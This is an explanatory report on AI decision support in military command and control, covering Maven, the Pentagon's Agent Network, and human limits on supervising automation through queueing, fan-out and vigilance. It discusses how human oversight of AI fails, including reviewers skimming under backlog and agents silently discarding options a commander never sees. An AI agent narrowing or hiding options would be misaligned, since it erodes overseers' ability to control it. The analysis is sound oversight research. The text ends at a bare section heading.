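# Can people keep up with AI in military command and control?

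## What does AI change in military command, and what is left to people?

Command and control, or C2, is the authority, people and systems by which a commander directs forces towards a goal. Most of the work happens in a headquarters, where a staff gathers reports, works out what they mean, prepares plans and passes on orders. Computers have helped with this since the 1970s, but AI now does more of the analysis and planning. It searches drone video for vehicles, ranks the aircraft that could attack them and drafts plans. People remain responsible for the result and have to supervise the software, check its recommendations and make the decision. Whether they can do so at the pace the software makes possible depends at least as much on their attention, memory and judgment as on the machines.

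*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as adjusting those conditions as the situation changes. The distinction matters for AI because software can take over much of the control without anyone giving up command. For example, a planning system that reorders a headquarters' priorities when new intelligence arrives is exercising control, even if no officer decided that it should.

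### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films what may be a mobile missile launcher under some trees. In a headquarters without AI, somebody has to be watching the feed to notice it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An analyst who spotted such a vehicle then looked for confirmation in radar tracks or intercepted signals, which sat in separate systems and sometimes arrived as printouts. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that gathering the data took 97 percent of the time.

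If the evidence held up, the analyst nominated the vehicle as a target. Targeting officers worked out courses of action, which are proposed plans that assign forces, routes and timing to a task. Here, the plans covered which aircraft or artillery battery could hit the launcher before it moved. Staff estimated the harm to civilians, and a military lawyer advised. A commander with authority over that kind of strike then approved or refused it.

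The Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts much of this on one screen. The launcher now moves through the headquarters like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans live video and draws a yellow box around the vehicle | An analyst confirms or corrects the label |
| Confirm | Lays radar, signals and other feeds over one map | The analyst judges what the vehicle is and nominates it |
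| Match | Ranks available weapons, using limits such as time to strike, distance and fuel | A targeting officer compares the options and picks one |
| Decide | Supplies the picture and the options | A commander weighs military value, law and risk to civilians |
| Strike and assess | Carries the order and shows sensor feeds of the result | Staff send the order and judge whether it worked |

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a single user goes through most of these steps. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the department's AI chief saying "left click, right click, left click" as he moves a detection into the targeting process. A working headquarters divides the steps among several people, though far fewer than before. According to one assessment quoted by CSIS, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of a celebrated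 targeting cell from the Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

That comparison measures output per person, not how many of the targets were the right ones. The 2,000 had also done more than carry data between terminals, because staff officers read the work they pass to each other and sometimes object to it. Richard and colleagues point out that this informal checking is lost when software takes over the coordination.

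### Which steps of the decision cycle AI performs

Military writers often describe the sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), devised by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. To orient is to make sense of what one has observed, using experience and context. A force that completes the loop faster than its opponent gains an advantage, because the opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

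*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision support in the first three steps of the observe-orient-decide-act loop. The software processes raw intelligence and assembles a picture from it (observe and orient), then generates and ranks courses of action (decide). Maven also extends to the fourth step, because the strike order goes out through the same interface. People still choose the course of action, correct the machine's labels, and do whatever part of orientation they have time for.

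However, the cycle describes a single decision-maker and leaves out who may authorise what and how headquarters at different levels exchange information. Richard and colleagues therefore prefer a scheme that the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes proposed in 2006, which asks three questions: who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Under that scheme, AI changes more than speed. Software that chooses which sensors to consult settles part of what the commander will know, and so part of what the commander can decide, before a person gives the final approval.

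### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision support system sorts information or recommends an action, which a person can accept or reject. Older systems ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, but developers now train these systems on data. US policy, as quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Maven is neither kind of weapon, because it can recommend a launcher but a person has to order the attack.

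A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until they approve, and *on the loop* if the system acts unless they stop it. For example, the operator of an air-defence battery is on the loop if the battery fires on incoming missiles by itself but the operator can veto it. The difference is large in practice because an operator who does nothing blocks the action when in the loop but allows it when on the loop.

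US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the policy was last revised, has pointed out that it does not require a human in the loop, although many officials believe it does. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a system like Maven, which shapes the choice of target but is not itself a weapon. The rule may change, because President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any version that would curtail human judgment.

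People's role also doesn't always depend on what the machine can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander under pressure could, at least technically, use the same equipment with less supervision.

### The systems now in use

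Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use AI to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a general platform for intelligence, targeting and, increasingly, command. According to CSIS, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Palantir has since added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so that staff can ask questions about the data in plain English, examine documents they upload and build their own assistants.

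Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. According to a Pentagon official, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a period that included the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Supervising AI recommendations is becoming an ordinary part of staff work for people who never trained as targeting specialists.

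NATO's version of the Maven Smart System connects command systems across the alliance and can run models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) dates the announcement to August and adds that about 550 people have used the system at the Joint Warfare Centre. A vice admiral told the defence publisher Janes that NATO intends the system for all its operational headquarters.

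The Pentagon's Agent Network goes further, using AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools, sources and subtasks. With Maven as first built, users open the map and look for themselves. The Department of War's June 2026 announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the new agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and bring commanders options "within seconds". (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are key contractors, and the first partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America.

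The department states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision with a commander. By that account, the commander is in the loop for the strike. But nobody approves each search an agent runs or each finding it discards, so people are at best on the loop for the work that produces the options. If an agent presents three options, the commander may have no way of knowing about a fourth that it left out. The "seconds" refer only to how fast the software produces options, and a commander still needs time to judge them.

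### What a supervisor has to keep in mind

Engineering psychologists call the job left to people supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did most to develop the idea, divided it into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Human review is narrower, because a person only checks one recommendation before anyone acts on it. An officer can review every recommendation conscientiously and still supervise badly, for instance by not noticing that the system has stopped reporting from one part of the front.

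The supervisor needs situation awareness to step in at the right moment. Mica Endsley, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, described its three levels in 1995. The first is perceiving what is there, such as a vehicle under the trees and a friendly patrol two kilometres away. The second is understanding what it means, in this case that the vehicle is a launcher and the port is within its range. The third is anticipating what comes next, for example that the crew will fire and drive off within ten minutes. Situation awareness is a state of the person, not the display, so a commander who has not had time to take in an accurate map still has poor awareness.

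Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. One ambiguous target can occupy an officer more than twenty routine ones, so the number of tasks is not a good measure of workload. When software takes over gathering data, it removes some workload but creates another kind, because somebody now has to check what it gathered.

### Five parts of complexity

The common worry that AI in command makes war too complex to follow covers five different pressures, and a remedy for one may not relieve another.

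AI gives people more items to consider. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software can get through it, but each object it flags is another item for a person to review. In a headquarters that receives continuous recommendations, the software's output determines how many items await review, regardless of the size of the staff.

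Reviewers have less time for each recommendation partly because the software produces more of them. If *n* recommendations an hour reach *c* reviewers, each recommendation gets at most 60*c*/*n* minutes of one person's attention. Four officers who receive 120 an hour and do nothing else have two minutes for each, or one minute if the software doubles its output. Time can also be short when there is only one item to review, such as an incoming missile, and a larger staff does not help then.

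The number of links between items grows faster than the number of items. Ten units on a map form 45 pairs in which one unit might affect the other, and twenty form 190. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that assigns supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three separate agents, one task each. Each agent returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces, so an officer who checks them one at a time will not find the conflict.

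Another difficulty is that people cannot fully inspect how these models reason, because developers train them on data instead of writing out their rules, and the methods for explaining a given output are partial. In another scenario from the same paper, an officer coming on watch inherits a map that mixes sensor reports with the system's inferences, and cannot tell them apart. These scenarios are hypothetical and based on the properties of AI agents, not on trials in a headquarters, but those properties are familiar from agents elsewhere.

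Last, the system's behaviour can change. Two staffs who give an agent the same problem may get different plans, and an agent with a memory can act differently in its third week than in its first, even if no one has installed a new version. Sometimes people deliberately replace the model. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools until a contract dispute in 2026 led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Another company's model can run behind the same interface but may make different mistakes from the ones officers have learned to look for.

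## How much can one person watch and decide at once?

An officer who reviews recommendations from a system such as Maven has to hold the facts of one case in mind, judge them, and then start again on the next, sometimes for hours. Psychologists have measured how well people do this since the 1940s. Engineers later used such measurements to estimate how many machines one person can supervise, and their estimates were low, often under a dozen. Field trials have since put more than a hundred robots under a single commander, who mostly gave orders to groups, which helps explain the higher number.

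### Memory, switching and long watches

Working memory holds information while a person uses it. In 1956, George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, based partly on how many digits people can repeat after hearing them once. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued that the capacity is about four. People can repeat more digits than that because they rehearse them silently and group them into familiar units, called chunks. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, a proposal for managing alerts on submarines, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) add that when people exceed the limit, their processing collapses rather than just slowing down.

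A single case can take up all four items a person can hold in mind: the suspected launcher's identity, its range, the position of the friendly patrol and the time before the crew drives off. The next case then competes for the same space.

Moving between cases also takes time. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell (1995) had people alternate between two trivial tasks, classifying a digit as odd or even and a letter as a vowel or consonant. People responded more slowly whenever the task changed, even when they knew the change was coming, and extra time to prepare shortened the delay but didn't eliminate it. These delays last a fraction of a second. In a headquarters, the bigger problem is probably that people have to rebuild their picture of an interrupted case, or that they confuse it with another one. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research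 on people who direct robot swarms, lists interference between information for different tasks as one reason switching harms performance.

People also get worse at detecting rare events during a long watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed targets as their watch went on. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in one-second steps and respond on the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour session.

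Crews of Patriot air-defence batteries keep watches of this kind. An officer who approves AI recommendations may be in a similar position if nearly all of them are right, because the officer has to catch the rare wrong one. Reading a recommendation takes more thought than watching a pointer, so the comparison is loose. The decline in accuracy is also partly avoidable. Mackworth's subjects maintained their accuracy when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

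### How busy an operator can be before errors rise

People perform worse when they have too much or too little to do. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) links very low workload to a loss of alertness that leaves operators out of the loop, and very high workload to demands beyond their mental capacity. An officer could face both in one watch if an hour of routine approvals is followed by a burst of urgent ones.

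Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, has done much of the research on the upper limit of what one person can manage. She and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 Navy personnel in a simulation where they redirected missiles in flight to new targets while handling other tasks. Participants managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance on three measures and their situation awareness fell significantly.

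Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance was significantly worse when utilisation exceeded about 70 percent. Utilisation is the share of time a person is actively engaged in a task, including time spent perceiving and thinking. Cummings and Mitchell call it a gross measure because it does not distinguish between the different things that keep an operator busy.

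People can start to fail while almost a third of their time is still free. One likely reason is that the free time often comes when nothing needs attention, and then several problems arrive at once. A staff planner who fills every minute of an officer's schedule leaves no time to handle these surges.

### Fan-out: how many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without loss of performance. The basic formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person takes to bring it back to that level.

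Each machine goes through a cycle of length NT + IT, and it occupies the operator only for the IT part. While it works alone, the operator can attend to others. The number of machines that fit into one cycle is therefore:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 1 minute, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11 drones. But an operator with 11 drones is busy every minute of the shift. Each drone takes up one eleventh of the operator's time, so an operator held to 70 percent utilisation could handle only seven.

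The formula also leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell identified three sources of delay:

- **Interaction:** the machine waits while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do. They count this as part of IT.
- **Queuing:** the machine waits while the operator deals with another one. People can switch quickly between complex problems but solve only one at a time.
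- **Lost situation awareness:** the machine waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. This can last from seconds to minutes.

They add the last two together as waiting time (WT), which gives:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With the same drones and the same intervention length, 1.5 minutes of waiting cuts capacity to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5, less than half of what it was without the delays.

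Cummings and Mitchell studied these delays in a simulation where one person supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes on their own, while the operator changed the plan after unexpected events and, in some cases, gave the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67 percent, and lost situation awareness was the main source of delay. Even with the operator on the loop, the cut was 36 percent. An operator on the loop has fewer decisions to make but still has to notice when something has gone wrong.

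The revised formula is hard to use because waiting time depends on how many machines the operator already has. A waiting time measured with four drones may be far too low for ten. Cummings and Mitchell therefore present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone can control, not a prediction. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, finds the older fan-out models often inaccurate and too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves, and partly because they cover only an operator who deals with one robot at a time.

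### Human review as a queue

Fan-out suits drones that need repeated attention. An officer who reviews targets or plans usually sees each recommendation once, so a queue is a better model. Suppose 12 recommendations arrive an hour and the reviewer can clear 15. The average recommendation will take 20 minutes to get through, even though the reviewer needs only four minutes for each and has five.

The standard result for such a queue is T = 1/(μ − λ), where T is the average time from arrival to decision, μ is the number of recommendations the reviewer can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. Here T is 1/(15 − 12) of an hour, or 20 minutes, of which 16 are spent waiting. If arrivals rise from 12 to 14 an hour, T rises to an hour. Recommendations wait because they arrive in bunches. When three arrive at once, two have to wait, and the reviewer cannot use earlier idle minutes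 to clear them.

The delay matters most for targets that move. If the launcher's crew will drive off in ten minutes, the share of recommendations that get a decision within that time is more useful than the average:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Decided within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 70% | 13 minutes | 53% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 39% |
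| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 15% |
| 15 or more | 100% | No stable average | Falls as the backlog grows |

The backlog grows for as long as recommendations arrive faster than the reviewer can assess them. If 20 arrive each hour, the reviewer falls behind by five an hour and ends an eight-hour watch with about 40 outstanding. Clearing them would take another 2 hours and 40 minutes, even if no more arrived.

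These figures assume that recommendations arrive randomly and independently, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer handles everything in order at a steady rate. If every review took exactly four minutes instead, the average time to a decision would be 12 minutes at 12 arrivals an hour and 32 minutes at 14. Delays would be longer if an AI system sent its recommendations in batches. A second reviewer on the same queue would cut the 60 minutes to about five.

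The least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers work at a steady rate. A reviewer with a growing backlog has a strong incentive to work faster by looking less carefully. At 14 arrivals an hour, cutting each review from four minutes to three reduces the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to 10. The formula doesn't account for whether a three-minute review still catches the errors that a four-minute one would.

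A person's capacity can also fall just when more work arrives. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine sailor who has to operate the boat's combat systems and also watch its computer network for intrusions. The sailor has less attention for the network in shallow water, near other ships and during frequent manoeuvres, which is also when an intrusion could do the most damage. The example comes from a design concept, not an experiment, but a headquarters under attack would plausibly have the same problem.

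Real teams eventually skip items instead of letting a queue grow forever. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey by Vectra AI, a security company, in which cybersecurity teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 percent of them. Vectra sells alert-handling software and so has an interest in such numbers, but they illustrate how an overloaded review process can keep running while most items get no review.

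### One commander and a hundred robots

Fan-out is often below a dozen, yet one person directed a swarm of more than 100 robots in trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at military training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answered "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

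The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The team had prepared a mission plan, and the commander started its phases and gave further orders, or tactics, such as surveying a building, as information came in. Software could choose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes, tried to get past obstructions and flew back when their batteries ran low. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

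This means fan-out should be counted in groups rather than individual robots. Suppose each robot could work alone for 15 minutes. A commander looking after 100 of them individually would have about nine seconds for each intervention, which is hardly enough to find the robot on the display. But one mission plan at Fort Campbell opened with eight tactics, each assigned to several vehicles. With eight groups and the same 15 minutes, the commander would have just over two minutes for each. The trial therefore fits the basic formula, as long as the groups really can work alone for that long.

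Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 percent, were in the overload range, and none were in the underload range.

The longest period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the communications network kept failing, while the commander was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the commander's workload generally stayed in the normal range, even with more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks at once.

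Something similar happened on the day visitors came to watch. While they were there, the commander sent out 74 real vehicles and tried to clear blockages early, and 16 percent of the estimates showed overload. After they left, the commander used 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, but under 5 percent of the estimates showed overload. Stress may explain part of the gap, since it raises heart rate and so inflates the estimates. Still, neither case suggests that the number of vehicles was the main source of load.

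The commanders' own accounts suggest that handling exceptions and losing trust in the software strained them. One felt "red lined" when unable to rely on automatic allocation and had to keep choosing vehicles individually. In one shift this meant picking simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew. The same commander described "flying blind" when position reports arrived half a minute late.

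There are several reasons not to treat 100 as a general limit:

- **The vehicles:** in the solo shifts with workload data, totals above 100 included simulated vehicles, which cannot get blocked. The shift with the most real ones, 140, had two commanders.
- **The commanders:** both had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years.
- **The support:** other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and told the commander which tasks to issue.
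- **The measurement:** the headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. One commander ranked vision as the largest part of the load.

Another simplification in OFFSET matters more for AI targeting. Printed codes stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the robots only had to read the codes. The commander therefore had to decide where to send robots but seldom whether a detection was correct, which is most of an analyst's work when reviewing a possible launcher. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more false identifications might increase the commander's workload. The study also measured only the commanders' workload, not the quality of their decisions.

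### Swarm experiments in 2026

Newer experiments are smaller but examine factors that OFFSET could not isolate. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed robots through a large language model while researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Both measures rose when something the task needed was missing and the volunteers had to send robots to look for alternatives, but stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task immediately with little help. These signals indicate stress, not decision quality, but they fit the OFFSET commanders' accounts.

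A real swarm also changes size as robots fail or join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants then had to name its colour and rate their workload. The swarm size changed from clip to clip, ranging from 4 to 24 drones.

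When the swarm grew or shrank by only two drones, the direction of the change hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect perceived workload. After a small decrease, people tended to rate a swarm as at least as demanding as one that had been that size all along. Changes of eight or more drones had a clearer effect on accuracy, which fell after increases and improved after decreases. A commander who suddenly inherits another unit's drones may therefore do worse than one who has had the same total for a while.

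Hunt and colleagues also found that the workload differences disappeared after large jumps, which they interpret as a mental reset. That interpretation seems to merit caution, because they had predicted that larger jumps would produce larger differences, and random variation could hide a small effect in a sample this size. The task is also artificial, since software could normally report a missing drone. Earlier research gives stronger support to their broader point that the number of robots a person can manage varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that no universal figure is practical.

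### What the US Army found in its networked command posts

A headquarters usually has more than one queue or swarm to watch. The US Army saw how this affects people when it tried out networked command equipment in a series of brigade-level exercises called the Network Integration Evaluations. *The New Equipment is Here, Now Comes the Hard Part* (Hawley and Swehla, 2018) covers the exercises from 2013 to 2017. A team from the Army Research Laboratory observed them from inside the command posts and interviewed commanders and staff. The team did not measure performance, so its findings show where people struggled but not how many decisions went wrong.

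Overload was worst in companies and smaller units, which received a lot of information and had to report upwards without a formal staff to help. One company commander told the researchers, "Sometimes, I don't know what I'm missing." This is a failure of the first level of situation awareness, and it is particularly awkward because the commander cannot tell what to look for.

In battalions and brigades, the most affected person was usually the battle captain, the officer who coordinates information flowing into and out of the command post. One artillery battle captain counted 13 sources he had to combine. He did not know the strengths and weaknesses of each, and had received no specific training for the role. Another battle captain had been in the Army for less than a year.

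Hawley and Swehla distinguish the load on commanders and their staffs from the load on someone at a console. Commanders and staffs usually struggled to make sense of information from many systems, some of which could not share maps with each other, rather than to perform too many separate actions. The queue formula would miss this difficulty because it treats each recommendation as a separate job. An officer with only three items waiting could still be overloaded if all three had to be combined to understand the situation.

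Many staff went back to paper maps, which had once been banned in the exercises. A general in charge of the evaluations said he could grasp the situation from a well-arranged map board in under 30 seconds, but not as readily from the digital displays. Hawley and Swehla are unsure why. Paper maps may show the whole situation at a glance in a way the screens did not, or the officers may have had more practice with them.

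### What practice, grouping and better tools can change

The number of chunks that working memory can hold appears more or less fixed, but practice can change how much each one contains. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, a student spent more than 230 hours practicing recalling strings of digits. His span rose from 7 digits to 79, largely because he was a keen runner and learned to code groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, his span dropped to about six. By the same logic, an experienced officer may see a familiar enemy formation as one chunk, but will lose that advantage when the enemy does something new.

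Practice can also shorten each intervention, and better autonomy can lengthen the time a machine works alone, but neither lets a person think through two hard problems at once. So if enough hard cases arrive together, a queue will still form, even with an expert reviewer and a well-designed screen.

Giving orders to groups of robots produces the largest gains in how many one person can control. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* describes studies in which workload stayed roughly constant as the swarm grew, because people commanded the group instead of each robot. This works as long as the robots are interchangeable and the software allocates them sensibly. Grouping helps much less with proposed strikes, because the evidence and the civilians nearby differ for each target. An officer who approves fifty strikes in a single decision has not reviewed each target.

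Better tools and training can remove the load that comes from the equipment rather than the job. Hawley and Swehla call this extraneous load and blame it on hard-to-use systems, poor integration and a lack of practice. They suggest the largest single cause was that people did not know how to use the systems, alone or as a team. Most staff members said they had received no formal training on their workstation and had taught themselves at the start of the exercise. Easier menus would help only up to a point, because people who can operate the system still have to learn how to command.

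The expertise is also hard to keep. Soldiers change posts often, and several staff members said that losing a few key specialists could significantly reduce what a unit could do. The OFFSET commanders had four years with one system, while a battle captain may have to learn new tools during the exercise.

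## Why is capable automation hard to supervise?

Officers learn to judge targets and plans mostly through practice, and software that handles the ordinary cases gives them less of it. They still have to step in when the software goes wrong. Research on pilots and control-room operators suggests that people often get worse at stepping in as automation improves, so more capable software may not solve the problem. Researchers disagree about how well that finding holds for experienced professionals, and there is little direct evidence on AI agents.

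### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, computers were taking over routine control of chemical plants and power stations. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation could make the human operators' contribution more crucial and their job harder.

She argues that a designer who sees operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These leftover tasks rarely make a sensible job. The operator watches the machine handle ordinary cases, then has to take over when a case is too unusual for it.

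Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only been watching may perform like a novice. Clumsy corrections create more work and make it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the last adjustment. This happens when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

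People also recall knowledge less well when they seldom use it, and Bainbridge argued that they develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. She reported a worry that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Maven may be in a similar period now, since many of the analysts who correct its labels presumably learned to recognise vehicles by watching video themselves, and their successors may never do so. Targeting also provides less feedback than running a chemical plant, where an operator can usually see whether a correction worked. An officer who rejects a strike may never find out whether the vehicle was really a launcher.

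Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't get that time and must act on very little information.

Watching a machine and calling for help when something goes wrong is hard to do for long, because attention flags (the vigilance decrement). Alarms therefore have to detect the rare faults, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Bainbridge added that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

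Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in checking the computer's decisions. A plant installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough for the original task, it is unclear why it should be good enough for this one. She called this "an impossible task". An officer looking at Maven's ranked list of weapons faces a milder version of the problem. The officer can see that the top option isn't absurd, but can't easily confirm that it beats thirty others on time, distance and fuel.

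The remedies she considered all have drawbacks. If people have to check decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. An army that did this would lose some of the speed it bought the software for. Operators can also maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising in a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because they give people the least practice on the job.

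*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it applies most directly to urgent headquarters work, such as hitting a launcher before it drives off. Bainbridge acknowledged that people can be impressive problem-solvers when they aren't short of time. A staff with a day to compare three courses of action is in a much better position than a plant operator with a minute to prevent an accident.

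### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching automation instead of doing the task are often slow to step in, or step in badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is confusing because an officer whose approval the system requires is formally in the loop but may still be mentally out of the loop.

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem with a navigation task. Participants chose routes, some with help from an expert system, an early form of AI that applies hand-written rules. Depending on the condition, they decided alone, received advice, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or left everything to the system. Then the system failed and they had to decide for themselves.

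In a study by Endsley and Kiris, people with lower situation awareness were slower to make decisions after the automation failed. Those who worked under full automation understood the situation less well than the others, though they perceived the basic facts about as well. Awareness fell less when people kept more control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lower awareness was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people think less about information when they don't need it to make a decision.

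It is hard to check whether a commander is keeping up, because a commander could point to every unit on the map and still not have worked out what the enemy is doing. Choosing routes in a laboratory is much simpler than commanding a brigade, so although the experiment supports a plausible mechanism, it doesn't show how much slower a real staff would be.

Takeovers can also fail because operators don't know enough about the automation. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a new automatic system activated in error and pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, an article based on an interview with Endsley, notes that pilots lacked adequate training in turning it off. These crews were fighting to control the aircraft, so their main problem was this lack of knowledge, which closer attention would not necessarily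 have fixed.

### Does better automation make things worse?

Endsley later argued more broadly, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum. If software is nearly always right, people have good reason to focus on other things, and they have seldom seen how it fails.

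More reliable software can reduce the number of errors that reach a commander even if reviewers become less vigilant. As an invented example, suppose a targeting system gets 50 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so 10 reach the commander. A better system gets only 5 wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch just 20 percent, so 4 reach the commander. If the headquarters uses the better system to process three times as many recommendations, however, 12 errors get through, which is more than before. The loss of vigilance is therefore mainly a reason not to count on human review as a strong second safeguard. Whether total harm rises depends on how far the catch rate falls and how much more the headquarters does with the software.

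Some of the evidence for the conundrum comes from aviation accidents. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had trouble understanding what the automation was doing. Accident counts leave out flights on which pilots took over successfully, so they can't establish how the odds of a successful takeover change as automation becomes more reliable.

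Endsley also reports that people are poor judges of their own situation awareness. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and their scores on objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. A commander who feels fully informed may therefore be mistaken and see no reason to check.

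One of Endsley's five ironies, that AI "is still not that intelligent", quickly became outdated, but the other four don't depend on it. If the conundrum is right, the rapid improvement in AI since 2023 makes it more important, because supervisors now see fewer obvious mistakes.

### Four stages of a task

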